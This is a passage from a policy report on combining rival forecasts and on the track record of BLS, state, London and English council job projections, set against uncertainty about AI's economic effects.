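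Stock and Watson attribute the 2001 recession to a sharp cut in business investment, especially in information technology. Macroeconomists now rank a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause of the next recession. It would be a similar shock, and a finance ministry shouldn't count on the consensus forecast to warn of it early.

Stock and Watson also tested forecasts that each used one leading indicator, such as share prices or new claims for unemployment benefit, over a period that included the recession. For growth a year ahead, the average squared error of the 36 single-indicator forecasts was about 10% larger than that of a benchmark using past growth alone. The plain average of the forecasts had a squared error 6% smaller than the benchmark's. Weighting the forecasts by each indicator's past accuracy made the squared error only 2% smaller than the benchmark's.

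A 6% cut in squared error lowers the typical miss on annual growth only slightly, from 2.03 points to about 1.97. A forecast using the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates had a squared error more than a third below the benchmark's, while one using a narrow measure of the money supply had almost three times the benchmark's error. But in 1999 nobody could tell which indicator would work. The interest-rate gap had given no early signal of the 1990 recession, and housing starts, which fell sharply in that recession, stayed strong through 2000.

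### Inflation models at the ECB

Performance-based weights can beat plain averages when models differ enough. *Forecast combination for euro area inflation*, an ECB working paper by Hubrich and Skudelny (2016), tested a group of short-term inflation models on data up to mid-2014. Some were single equations, and others let prices, wages and oil costs affect one another. Most forecast the five main components of consumer prices separately, from fresh food to services, and Hubrich and Skudelny added up the results.

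One study compared a plain average with the simpler of Bates and Granger's schemes, which ignores correlations between the models' errors. The weights were based on each model's errors over the previous two years, and another version gave more weight to the most recent errors.

The performance-based weights gave significantly better forecasts than the plain average, the opposite of what Stock and Watson found for growth. The best single model varied with the period, the horizon and the measure of inflation, and the weights shifted markedly around the financial crisis. Inflation figures are published every month, so a bank can soon see which models have started to forecast poorly.

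Even with monthly data, the ECB's method is limited because all the models may be biased in the same way during a large shock, as Hubrich and Skudelny acknowledge. Euro-area inflation in 2009 was 0.3%. Private forecasters and public institutions, including the IMF, the OECD and the European Commission, had been forecasting it since January 2008, but their figures didn't come close until the middle of 2009. Until then, the forecasts were quite diverse but all too high.

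Forecasters often try to correct for such events by hand, using information their models don't include. Makridakis and colleagues recall that these adjustments didn't improve on purely statistical forecasts in the second M competition. Two of the five M5 winners did benefit from adjustments, but they calculated these from other data and forecasts rather than relying on judgement alone.

### Epidemics and climate

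From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from more than 90 research groups, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a combined forecast. The Hub first averaged the forecasts' quantiles and later switched to their median. Its researchers also tested weighting teams by past accuracy, but concluded that the equally weighted median was a good choice because the teams' relative performance kept changing.

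The combination gave the most consistently accurate forecasts of deaths between April 2020 and October 2021. About a third of the 27 individual models with regular submissions throughout that period failed to beat a naive baseline. Even with combining, the error twenty weeks ahead was three to five times the error one week ahead.

Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because they follow infections by several weeks, so much of the information needed to predict them is already in the data. The combined case forecasts did badly when infections suddenly surged or peaked. Most of the models extended recent trends in some form, so they tended to miss these changes at the same time. The CDC eventually stopped publishing the combined case forecasts.

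In Britain, modellers advising the government combined several teams' estimates of R, the number of people each infected person goes on to infect. The statisticians involved preferred equal weights to the usual method of giving more weight to more precise estimates. A model can appear precise because it leaves out sources of uncertainty, and the usual method would then give it more weight. The logarithmic pool has the same weakness.

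Climate researchers have more experience combining forecasts that nobody can check for decades. For years, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) mostly weighted climate models equally when averaging their projections. The average generally matched observed features of the climate better than a typical single model. But modelling centres share code and assumptions, so their models' errors are correlated too.

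Weighting climate models equally became harder to defend when several of the newest ones projected faster warming than other evidence supported. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC therefore projected global temperature by combining the models with observations of past warming and separate estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, instead of relying on the models' plain average.

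Climate researchers could make that correction because they could compare the models' simulations of the past century with measured temperatures. No such record exists for transformative AI. Researchers can use surveys to check the inputs to the AI forecasts, but surveys provide little evidence about how an economy would respond once AI took over most cognitive work.

### Averaging as a safer default

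An official who needs one number for a budget might argue that an average is safer than relying on one model. For routine forecasting, the evidence supports that view. Teams in the M5 forecasting competition could submit many sets of forecasts but had to select one for the final scoring. According to Makridakis and colleagues, 672 teams had submitted at least one set that would have beaten the best benchmark, but only 415 selected a set that did. The other 257 chose a worse set, even though they could test their methods on more than five years of sales data.

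*Averages of Forecasts*, an empirical study of simple averages, found that averaging more methods improves accuracy and makes it vary less from one combination to another. The choice of methods therefore matters less when an official averages many of them.

*Pooling of Forecasts* (2002) shows that a combined forecast can beat single models after a sudden shift in conditions, and that a model that used to add nothing may become the best one. This is a good reason to keep the high AI growth forecasts even though they would have fitted the past decade badly. It is a weaker reason to average them with the low ones, since an official can consider both without blending them into a single figure.

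Averaging forecasts is also safe mostly when it is done many times. A retailer that forecasts thousands of products every month can accept a moderate error on each, because the total cost is lower than if it sometimes picked a very bad model. A treasury will go through the next decade only once. In the earlier pooling example, the economy reaches 122 or 191 after ten years, and the average forecast is 140. Planning for 140 instead of 122 reduces the treasury's largest possible error from 69 to 51, but guarantees an error of at least 18 if either body is right.

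Rival forecasts of next year's growth usually differ by much less than ten-year forecasts that disagree about transformative AI, and the treasury can revise its plans at the next budget. Combined economic forecasts have been tested under these short-term conditions, mostly with horizons of two years or less and outcomes that arrive every month or quarter. Averaging is a sensible default there, though it won't catch a recession like the one in 2001. None of the tests covers the first arrival of a technology that changes an economy's growth severalfold. A public body that has to publish a single ten-year figure may still choose an average, but it doesn't have to base pensions, training places and borrowing limits on it. For those decisions, it can refuse to average, as some local planners in England did with rival job forecasts, and check each decision against the separate forecasts.

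## The accuracy of regional job projections

People who plan training courses usually start from a job projection rather than a forecast of AI's effect on growth. A job projection is an estimate of how many people, such as nurses, electricians or office clerks, a region will employ in an occupation in about ten years. Governments have published these projections for decades, so researchers can compare old ones with actual employment, which nobody can yet do for ten-year forecasts of AI.

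### How a state builds a projection

Regional job projections in the United States start from national ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects the labour force ten years ahead, then economic growth, and then employment in each of about 300 industries. It divides each industry's jobs among about 800 occupations using a table called the National Employment Matrix, described in BLS's *Handbook of Methods*. An industry's mix of occupations is called its staffing pattern.

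Each state then makes its own projections. Arizona publishes the procedure in *Methodology*, which New Mexico and California wrote and Arizona adopted because the states' methods are so alike. For example, insurers in a hypothetical state might employ 10,000 people, including 800 claims adjusters, who work out how much to pay for a damaged car or roof.

1. The analysts look up the national projection for the industry. Suppose BLS expects insurance employment to grow 2%.
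2. They adjust it for the state's share of the industry. If the state's insurers have been growing faster than the nation's, a calculation called shift-share carries some of that lead forward. Suppose this raises growth to 5%, or 10,500 jobs. (Some states extend their own past trend instead.)
3. They apply the staffing pattern. Claims adjusters hold 8% of insurance jobs, which gives 840.
4. They multiply that share by a change factor, BLS's estimate of how an occupation's share of an industry will change. With a factor of 0.9, the share falls to 7.2% and the projection to 756.

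The analysts then raise the other occupations' shares slightly, so that the industry still adds up to 10,500 jobs, and repeat the steps for every other industry that employs claims adjusters. In this state the number of adjusters falls 5.5% even though insurance grows. If the analysts had projected 15% growth for insurance, the state would have 828 adjusters, or 3.5% more than today. The two results differ only in the assumed growth of the state's insurance industry. Both use the federal government's 10% cut, which is where new technology mostly enters the calculation.

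Oregon's analysts, for example, apply the BLS change factors and adopt the BLS assumption that technology displaces jobs gradually, according to Sarah Cunningham's *The Jobs Most Likely to Be Affected by Artificial Intelligence in Oregon* (2026). The table compares Oregon's results with the national ones in BLS's *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026).

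| Projected change in jobs, 2024–34 | United States | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 3.1% | 6.4% |
| Data scientists | 33.5% | 32.5% |
| Tutors | 0.6% | 9.7% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 0.2% | −2.6% |
| Medical transcriptionists | −4.9% | 2.5% |
| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | −5.1% | −7.2% |
| All office and administrative support | −3.9% | −1.3% |

Medical transcriptionists type up doctors' recordings, and BLS projects fewer of them because software can now do much of that work. Oregon projects slightly more, probably because it expects its health care workforce to grow much faster than the nation's. Oregon projects a steeper fall in claims adjusters than BLS does, and it expects its insurance industry to shrink a little.

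Both columns show growth of about 33% for data scientists, but the second figure is closer to a copy of the first than to independent confirmation of it. BLS notes that each state has its own method but all use its long-term projections as an input. BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* explains that the agency cannot test its occupational projections against rival ones because every comparable projection derives from its own in some way. Fifty state projections therefore contain something close to one judgement about technology. If that judgement is wrong, they will all be wrong in the same direction, and averaging them will not correct the error.

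### The record in 36 states

The Federal Reserve's career-planning website has to show visitors either national or state job projections. To find out which are more accurate, Kyle Fee and Theresa Dunne compared both with what happened between 2014 and 2024. Their paper, *Estimating Occupational Employment*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland published in August 2026, covers 16,398 combinations of occupation and state, drawn from 647 occupations and 36 states. Many states had not kept their old projections, so Fee and Dunne recovered 14 states' figures from the Internet Archive.

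They also tested a third method, which needs no model and assumes that an occupation will grow as much in the next ten years as it did from 2009 to 2014.

| | National projection | State projection | Past trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average miss (MAE), percentage points | 28.2 | 28.5 | 34.7 |
| Correlation with actual growth | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Direction right | about 60% | about 60% | about 50% |
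| Average growth projected (outturn 8.3%) | 5.2% | 10.6% | 8.7% |

The average miss was more than three times the average growth. Suppose a state has 10,000 workers in an occupation and projects 10% growth, to 11,000. With an average miss, the actual number would be about 8,150 or 13,850, and a college would plan very differently for each. The Cleveland Fed gave more weight to state-occupation combinations with more workers, so small occupations don't explain the size of the average miss.

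The last row shows why a planner needs the MAE as well as the bias. The past trend came within half a point of average growth, but its correlation with actual growth was close to zero. An accurate average doesn't help someone choose a single occupation to train for.

If projected and actual growth both followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.27 would mean that, of two occupations, the one with the higher state projection would grow faster about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Real growth rates are more lopsided than bell curves, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that careers advisers should read little into a ranking of individual jobs.

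The Cleveland Fed found that the state projections, whose analysts know about local employers, had a mean absolute error statistically indistinguishable from that of the national projections. The website will keep the national projections because they cover more occupations. Averaging the two would probably help very little, though nobody has tried it on these data. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, averaging would cut the typical error by about 5%, from 28 points to a little under 27.

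Some states did much better than others. Connecticut and Wyoming had average misses below 23 points, while Nevada's was 37.7 and Idaho's 40.9. The Cleveland Fed could not explain the spread. States follow a common framework but differ in data quality and in how they use reviewers' comments. Luck may account for much of the spread, since there is only one decade to compare and a single large employer moving in or out can make a small state's projections inaccurate. This one result is therefore not enough reason to choose Connecticut's method.

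During the 2010s many people expected self-driving lorries to replace truck drivers. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) recounts that BLS staff considered this and made no adjustment, because they judged that regulation and safety concerns would delay the technology. They were right, and the number of heavy truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023. Yet actual growth from 2014 to 2024 was more than 15 points above the average state projection, and the state projections were the closest of the three. The error most likely came from the industry step. BLS had projected 4.8 million jobs in transport and warehousing for 2024, and there were 6.7 million, according to its *Industry Projections Evaluation*.

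Errors of this size would also hide most of what AI might do to a single occupation in a single state. Unemployment among cognitive workers in 2030 is 15 percentage points higher in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario than in their modest one. Losing 15% of the jobs in an occupation would be very hard on its workers, but it is only about half the average projection error.

### Why BLS's own evaluation looks better

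BLS checked the same decade and reported that it had correctly projected whether an occupational group would grow or decline 86% of the time. This is higher than the Cleveland Fed's 60%, but the two tests measured different things.

The main difference is the level of detail. BLS scored 22 broad groups, such as "sales" or "construction", for the whole country. The Cleveland Fed scored single occupations in single states, where a factory closure or a new hospital can outweigh everything else. Most of these local events cancel out in a national group.

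Getting the direction right is also easier when nearly everything grows. Employment rose in 18 of the 22 groups between 2014 and 2024, so guessing growth for every group would have been right 82% of the time. BLS did less well on industries, getting the direction right for 69% of major sectors. It projected declines in utilities, information, manufacturing and the federal government, but all four grew. The Cleveland Fed notes that the 86% figure is higher than in earlier evaluations partly because BLS changed how it matches old occupation codes to new ones.

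BLS projected that occupations would grow 6.5% on average, but they grew 12.9%. It attributes the gap partly to the recoveries after the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, which its method deliberately leaves out. BLS projected that ten groups would grow at about the average rate, but only one did. Fourteen groups grew faster than average.

The most revealing test compares BLS's projections with a model in which each occupation keeps its 2014 share of total employment. BLS added up how far each occupation's actual share was from its projected share, in percentage points.

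| Total miss in employment shares | BLS | No-change model | BLS closer in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 broad groups | 9.6 | 11.5 | 13 of 22 |
| Detailed occupations | 19.6 | 21.1 | 475 of 820 |

Compared with the no-change model, BLS's change factors and industry models made the total miss about a sixth smaller for broad groups and 7% smaller for detailed occupations. BLS did clearly better than the no-change model for office work, factory production and health practitioners. It did worse for transport and for health care support, where the share of employment hardly moved. Scoring shares also leaves out any error in projected total employment. If every occupation had ended up 10% larger than BLS projected, every share would have matched its projection and BLS would have scored perfectly, but the Cleveland Fed's measure would have recorded a miss for each occupation.

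So the two evaluations agree more than they appear to from their headline numbers. BLS has modest skill at predicting how the mix of jobs will shift, mostly at the level of broad groups, but very little at predicting how many jobs a given occupation will have in a given place.

### An older test and its remedy

Goldstein and Cruze found similar weaknesses in *An evaluation of State projections of industry, occupational employment* (1987), which examined the first projections (for 1976 to 1982) that states had made with BLS occupational data. They had industry figures for 20 states (counting the District of Columbia) and occupational figures for 15.

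The states' projections got the direction of change right in 61.8% of occupational cases, very close to the 60% of four decades later. The states had projected growth in 95.6% of cases, but only 59.2% grew, so here too always guessing growth would have done nearly as well. When an industry shrank, its state had projected the decline less than one time in six. Errors were largest, at 39%, for industries that lost more than 15% of their jobs, and smallest, at 9%, for those that grew modestly.

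Goldstein and Cruze considered three explanations for the errors. The states' statistical methods extended the trends of about 1960 to 1976, a period of steady growth. Analysts may also have been reluctant to publish a decline for fear of causing one, though Goldstein and Cruze could not confirm this from the data. Finally, 1982 was the bottom of a deep recession. They estimated that without the recession, the errors for fast-shrinking industries in six states would have been about a quarter smaller, which left most of the error unexplained. They concluded that long-run changes in trade and technology had arrived too late to show in the historical data, and that no statistical model could have projected them accurately.

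They then split the occupational errors into those caused by wrong industry totals and those caused by wrong staffing patterns. Across 1,790 cases, the states had projected 440,105 jobs too many in total. Wrong staffing patterns added 625,404 jobs, 3.4 times the 185,299 that wrong industry totals subtracted. No state had projected any change in staffing patterns, so each assumed, for example, that an insurer would employ the same mix of occupations in 1982 as in 1976.

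States were already adopting the BLS change factors as a remedy when Goldstein and Cruze wrote, and the two researchers urged more of them to do so. This was sensible, since few states can afford to study technology in hundreds of occupations. States also lose little accuracy by sharing a staffing pattern. When Goldstein and Cruze used one pattern for seven south-eastern states instead of seven separate ones, the average error rose by only about half a point. But the states, which used to make the crude assumption that nothing would change, now all rely on the same BLS judgment of how much technology will change staffing.

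### London and three outside forecasters

London's city government has a more varied set of forecasts because it can compare its own projections with those of outside firms. Rocks (2020), in *Performance of GLA Economics' employment projections*, reviewed nine rounds of projections that the city's economists published between 2002 and 2017. The projections combine jobs and output data going back to 1971 with an assumed growth rate for the city's economy. Transport and land-use planners use them to decide how much capacity London will need in about twenty years. For each round, Rocks also collected forecasts by three unnamed outside organisations.

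The table gives six of the nine rounds. Each figure is the error in projected job growth, in percentage points a year, so a minus sign means the forecast was too low. The last column is the error a planner would have made by averaging all four.

| Round | London | Outside 1 | Outside 2 | Outside 3 | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| 2005 | −0.9 | −1.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
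| 2009 | −1.2 | −1.7 | −1.7 | −1.3 | −1.5 |
| 2011 | −2.2 | −1.9 | −1.9 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| 2013 | −1.9 | −2.0 | −1.4 | −1.5 | −1.7 |
| 2017 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −1.3 | −1.1 | −1.1 |

Over all nine rounds, 34 of the 36 forecasts were too low. From 2005 on, the actual figure never fell between two of the forecasts, so averaging them did no better than picking one at random. The 2013 projection put London at 5.12 million jobs in 2018, but the actual number was 5.92 million.

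Rocks gives two reasons why the projections were too low. Statisticians repeatedly revised past figures upwards, for example by 4.2% for 2008 between two of the rounds, so several projections started from too low a base. More importantly, British employers hired far more people after the financial crisis than output growth would normally have required. Economists call the resulting weakness in output per worker the productivity puzzle. All four forecasters wrongly expected the old relationship between output and jobs to return.

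AI could break the same relationship in the other direction. If it raised output per worker quickly, a method like London's would tend to project too many jobs, and outside forecasters who relied on the same history would probably agree with the projection.

The review also shows that a projection can correlate closely with the outturn and still be inaccurate. London's 2013 projection was more than 10% too low on average, yet its correlation with the outturn was 0.99 because both series rise every year. The Cleveland Fed's figure of 0.23 looks far worse, but it measures whether the projections picked out the fast-growing occupations, which is much harder.

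The third outside organisation was closest in six of the nine rounds, but this is weak evidence for giving it more weight in planning. The periods that Rocks scored overlap, and most of them end in 2018. The organisation was usually the least pessimistic during one long jobs boom, so its six wins are closer to a single success than to six independent ones. In a slump, its forecasts might have been the furthest out.

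### How the projections treat new technology

BLS assumes that labour productivity and technology will advance at about their historical pace. It argues from past experience that employers take years to reorganise work around a new tool, and that jobs have usually disappeared more slowly than technologists expected. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) acknowledges that if technology advanced much faster than before, the agency's methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results". This is the newest release, published on 27 August 2026, and it covers 2025 to 2035.

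Because of two features of the BLS method, the job totals reflect little of the disagreement about AI. The first is that BLS assumes full employment in the final year of the projection, so the projected number of jobs roughly equals the labour force minus people briefly between jobs. A BLS projection therefore cannot include the 11.9% unemployment of Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, whatever effect AI has.

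The second is how BLS treats productivity. BLS explains that if AI raised productivity by the same amount in every industry, output would be higher and employment would be unchanged. AI would alter the projections only if it raised productivity more in some industries than in others, and BLS has no data to estimate such differences. A treasury expecting 2% growth and one expecting 15% could therefore use the same BLS employment total, which is not evidence for either forecast. A projection that jobs will grow 3.5% by 2035 does not show that BLS has weighed the dramatic AI forecasts and rejected them. BLS warns that it does not intend its figures as a forecast.

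BLS does adjust its projections for individual occupations. Its staff used published scores of each occupation's exposure to AI to decide which ones to research, and then changed the matrix only where they found what the agency calls "convincing evidence for a change". According to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, most of the latest changes are in computing, arts and media, business administration and legal services.

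Adjusting projections only on convincing evidence avoids false alarms but understates real changes. Photographic process workers developed film and made prints, and by the early 2000s digital cameras were plainly replacing film. BLS projected that their jobs would fall 23.6% from 2004 to 2014, although the historical data showed no decline yet. Machovec and colleagues present this as a success, and the direction was right, but employment fell from 86,300 to 28,800, a drop of 67%, nearly three times as large as projected. Refusing to adjust for self-driving lorries, however, was entirely right.

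The same thing happened in a growing occupation, data science. BLS projected that the number of data scientists would grow 23%, but it rose 553%, according to the abstract of Heppner's *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (2024). Part of that rise may be relabelling, because the American classification had no separate category for data scientists before its 2018 revision, and some of them must have been doing similar work under other titles. Even a fraction of the increase would have been far above the projection. Across all occupations, Heppner finds that BLS often gets the direction right but has understated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three.

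Heppner's case also shows a gap in the Cleveland Fed's test, which left out occupations whose codes had changed. This excluded new occupations, which have no consistent code and are where technology does the most to make projections wrong. The average miss of 28 points therefore probably understates the error for the jobs that AI will affect most.

The AI adjustments so far are small compared with these errors. BLS projected that employment of claims adjusters would fall 4.4% from 2023 to 2033, and a year later it projected a 5.1% fall from 2024 to 2034. Its projection for paralegals dropped from 1.2% growth to 0.2%. For 2023–33, it expected employment of software developers to grow 17.9%, arguing that cheaper software would raise demand by more than AI reduced the work per program. The newest release changes the overall projections very little.

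| Projected change in jobs | 2024–34 | 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| Health care support | 12.4% | 13.3% |
| Sales | −2.0% | −1.4% |
| Office and administrative support | −3.9% | −4.0% |

The projected rate for office work moved by a tenth of a point in a year when AI systems improved greatly. We should expect this from BLS because it extends historical relationships, and it would say that a year of new models is not yet a change in employment. But its projections will therefore respond to AI only after AI has changed hiring enough to show in the data.

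There are early signs of such a change. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed to AI* (2026) reports on 18 occupations that BLS had identified as exposed to AI, which have about 10 million jobs. Employment in them fell 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose 0.8%. That fits the direction BLS had projected for office work, but a gap of one percentage point over one year is compatible with nearly every AI forecast.

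In August BLS also began to publish a rating of how exposed each occupation is to AI, from low to very high. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combines five outside measures. Three estimate which tasks AI could do in principle, and two track what people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot for. BLS ranks all occupations on each measure and groups those with similar ranks. It says the ratings are not a forecast of job losses, wages or adoption. The ratings are relative, so an occupation can be rated "low" even if AI takes over much of its work, as long as other occupations are more exposed. The three theoretical measures assume AI no more capable than that of mid-2023.

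### Using job projections in a regional AI plan

BLS advises readers to focus on the direction and relative size of changes rather than exact numbers, and the accuracy of its past projections supports that advice for broad occupational groups. The newest projections show employment growing 13.3% in health care support and shrinking 4.0% in office support, so a region could reasonably add places on care courses faster than on office courses. The strongest AI scenarios support the same choice, since in them AI takes over far more office work than physical care.

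Projections for broad groups are more reliable because errors in single occupations partly cancel out, but AI could weaken this advantage. Suppose a group contains thirty occupations of equal size, each with a typical error of 28 points. If the errors come mostly from local accidents and have a correlation of only 0.1, the error for the whole group is about 10 points. If the correlation is 0.5, it is about 20. Billing clerks, secretaries and customer service staff have always faced some of the same pressures, but a system that could do all three jobs would affect them at once, and the projection for the whole group would then be nearly as far off as those for the single occupations. The groups whose projections look safest to rely on, judging by 2014 to 2024, may not be safe in the 2030s.

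Detailed regional job projections cannot help a planner choose between AI forecasts. Their normal errors are larger than the differences in employment that the AI forecasts imply. They also take their technology assumption from BLS, so when a regional projection matches a cautious AI forecast, the match only reflects BLS's cautious assumption. That assumption may also be out of date, because states usually update their ten-year projections every two years, and BLS based its 2023–33 set on what it knew in June 2024.

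Jobs and Skills Australia's *Jobs and Skills Atlas Methodology* (2026) explains that the agency's online atlas projects employment only for the country as a whole. For each region, the atlas gives an experimental monthly estimate of how many people now work in each occupation. California's employment department (EDD) plans something similar for AI. It will combine the state's own job data with exposure measures such as the BLS ratings to watch for changes. A college cannot work out from current figures how many technicians to train for 2036, but these figures may mislead less than regional projections because they don't depend on a ten-year assumption about technology.

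A state that still needs a ten-year number can run the projection twice to show how much it depends on assumptions about AI. This is simple to do because the change factor is a single figure for each occupation in each industry. In the invented insurance state, the BLS-style factor of 0.9 gave 756 claims adjusters. A factor of 0.5, for a future in which software assesses most damage from photographs, gives 420. The local part of the calculation is the same in both, so the gap of 336 jobs comes entirely from the disagreement about AI. A thorough version would also change the industry totals and drop the assumption of full employment, because displaced adjusters might not find other work immediately. Neither figure would be more accurate than the record of past projections suggests, but a college reading them would know which assumption it was relying on.

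## How local planners in England handled rival job forecasts

An English council has to adopt a local plan, which decides where people may build over about twenty years. The plan needs a figure for how much land employers will require. Councils buy job forecasts for their district from specialist firms, and the firms often disagree. A council has to settle on a figure rather than present two forecasts with their assumptions. Its choice is on record, and developers and residents can challenge it.

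The amount of land needed depends as much on the type of job as on the total number. In *Buckinghamshire Employment and Retail Evidence* (2025), the planning consultancy Lichfields allows 14 square metres of floor space for an office worker and at least 65 for a warehouse worker. On a typical out-of-town site, a thousand extra office jobs would need about 3.5 hectares, while a thousand warehouse jobs would need at least 16.

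Job forecasts also affect housing, because workers need homes. In 2016 each council assessed its own housing need, partly from expected jobs. The number now comes from a national formula, and Buckinghamshire Council's *Draft Local Plan for Buckinghamshire* (2026) gives the county's target as about 91,000 homes by 2045. Councils still check whether the new homes would house enough workers.

Under the planning guidance in force in 2016, councils were to assess the likely change in jobs from past trends, economic forecasts or both, "as appropriate". This left them to decide what to do when forecasts conflicted. A planning inspector then examined each council's plan in public, so the council had to be able to defend its choice.

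### The Cotswold review

Cotswold, a rural district in Gloucestershire, bought job forecasts from two firms, Cambridge Econometrics and Oxford Economics, in August 2014 and November 2015. In 2014 the firms nearly agreed, expecting 5,000 and 4,800 new jobs between 2014 and 2031. In 2015 Cambridge Econometrics expected 4,700 and Oxford Economics 6,000. The council hired a consultancy, Nupremis, to examine the difference, and *Review of Economic Forecasts for Cotswold District Council* (Blaken and Lazarus, 2016) reported the results.

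The two firms had similar job figures for 2009, but for 2014 Cambridge Econometrics estimated 53,400 jobs and Oxford Economics 51,200. That gap of 2,200 is larger than the 1,300 between their forecasts of growth from 2014 to 2031. Adding each firm's growth to its own 2014 figure gives about 58,100 jobs in 2031 for Cambridge Econometrics and 57,200 for Oxford Economics, so Cambridge Econometrics expected more jobs despite forecasting less growth. A council that measured growth from 2011 instead of 2014 would have seen higher growth in the Cambridge Econometrics forecast.

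Blaken and Lazarus rejected a plain average as "not an adequate substitute for an informed review", mainly because the forecasts were volatile. In the neighbouring area of Cheltenham, Gloucester and Tewkesbury, the forecast from a third firm, Experian, rose 85% between its 2014 and 2015 versions, while Cambridge Econometrics' latest forecast fell 29%. This is a weak argument against averaging, because averaging dampens swings that firms don't share. A better argument is that an average would have hidden why the firms disagreed.

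They compared each firm's forecast for twelve sectors with recent local data, with the firm's forecasts for the county, region and UK, and with local policy. Where a figure looked out of line, they replaced it. For example, Cambridge Econometrics expected jobs in finance and business services to grow 8% in Cotswold and 12% across Gloucestershire, although the sector had grown by more than 40% in Cotswold in the previous five years. Using the 12% rate for Cotswold raised the forecast from 814 new jobs to 1,200.

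The oddest figures were for farming, where Cambridge Econometrics showed jobs rising from 1,900 to 3,100 in a single year, then falling 35% by 2031. The reviewers cut the 2014 figure to 2,300 but kept the 35% fall, which reduced the expected loss from 1,108 jobs to 805.

| New jobs, 2014–31 | Cambridge Econometrics | Adjusted | Oxford Economics | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and business services | 814 | 1,200 | 2,713 | 2,415 |
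| Government services | 954 | 569 | 264 | 264 |
| Agriculture | −1,108 | −805 | −523 | −523 |
| Wholesale and retail | 562 | 562 | 935 | 553 |
| Accommodation and food | 1,394 | 1,394 | 855 | 855 |
| Construction | 1,183 | 1,183 | 1,162 | 1,162 |
| Other services | 950 | 950 | 910 | 910 |
| Five remaining sectors | −11 | −11 | −294 | −294 |
| All sectors | 4,737 | 5,042 | 6,023 | 5,342 |

Five changes reduced the gap between the firms from about 1,300 jobs to 300. The review gives the adjusted totals as 5,000 and 5,350.

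### Whether the adjustments improved the forecasts

The adjusted totals are close to what averaging would have given. The midpoint of the reviewers' adjusted figures is 5,192 jobs. The average of the two firms' 2015 forecasts is 5,380, a difference of 11 jobs a year, and the average of all seven forecasts the reviewers collected is about 5,000.

The firms also agree far more closely on total jobs than on jobs in each sector. The differences between their sector forecasts, added up regardless of direction, come to about 4,800 jobs before the adjustments and 3,100 after. The gap in the total fell by three-quarters, but the sector differences fell by only a third. Oxford Economics still forecasts twice as many new jobs in finance and business services as Cambridge Econometrics, which forecasts more in hotels and restaurants. A council deciding between office sites and tourism would have learned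 little from the near-agreement on the total.

All five changes moved one firm's sector figure towards the other's. If the reviewers had tested each figure without regard to the rival forecast, they would probably have moved some figures apart. They left both firms' growth forecasts for "other services" in Cotswold alone because the two were "broadly aligned", at 24% from Cambridge Econometrics and 23% from Oxford Economics. But Cambridge Econometrics expected only 9% growth nationally, a much wider difference than the one that led the reviewers to cut its government services figure. An estimate from official data also suggested that the sector had lost jobs between 2009 and 2014.

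The adjusted total also depends heavily on the choice of comparison. If the reviewers had raised Cambridge Econometrics' finance and business growth to the UK rate of 18% instead of the county's 12%, the total would have been about 5,600. If they had instead cut growth in "other services" to the UK rate, it would have been about 4,450. Both choices are defensible under the reviewers' own tests, and the difference between the two totals is nearly as large as the gap the reviewers set out to close.

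The forecasts run to 2031, so nobody can check their accuracy yet. A job count in 2031 could show that both firms were badly wrong, but not which adjusted total was better, because the totals differ by 300 jobs and the firms' estimates for 2014 differed by 2,200. The method may bring modest gains, because figures for a small district are noisy and replacing an unusual local rate with the county's removes some of the noise. But the Cleveland Fed found that state projections were no more accurate than national ones, so neither making local adjustments nor removing them is likely to affect accuracy much.

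Greater Cambridge, which covers the city and the surrounding district of South Cambridgeshire, offers a limited check on upward adjustments to job forecasts. In 2022 the consultancy Iceni Projects started from a Cambridge Econometrics forecast and raised the projected growth in sectors with strong records, such as life sciences and IT. Iceni's *Greater Cambridge Employment and Housing Needs Update 2024-2045* (2025) compares the results with job growth from 2020 to 2023.

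| | New jobs, 2020–23 | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline forecast | 13,300 | 4,100 too high |
| With sector increases, central | 15,900 | 6,700 too high |
| With sector increases, high | 16,600 | 7,400 too high |
| Outturn, as Iceni estimates it | 9,200 | |

The sector increases made the forecast worse. This isn't strong evidence against them, because the test covers only three years, including the pandemic, and the consultancy designed the increases for a twenty-year plan. But it does show how local knowledge can mislead. Iceni measured the fast growth from a low point in 2011 to a high point in 2020 and assumed it would continue for five more years.

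### Who pays for a forecast and who contests it

Cotswold District Council paid for its review. A council facing local opposition to new housing might prefer a low job figure, and one seeking investment might prefer a high one. Nothing in the review suggests that the council asked for a particular answer, and the reviewers advised it to consider the original forecasts as well as the adjusted ones. An inspector had endorsed the same approach in nearby Stroud, which is evidence that the reasoning was acceptable but doesn't show that the forecast was accurate.

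Landowners and developers usually want higher forecasts. In Milton Keynes, Savills (2026), a property firm acting for the site promoter Richborough Commercial, argued that the area had an "acute deficit" of industrial and logistics land and submitted its own assessment of need. In Greater Cambridge, *Representations to the Greater Cambridge Local Plan Regulation 18 Draft* called for more ambitious assumptions about housing and jobs. Consultancies also work for both sides. Iceni Projects wrote the *Greater Cambridge Housing and Economic Development Needs Assessment* (2020) for a landowners' group and later produced the councils' evidence.

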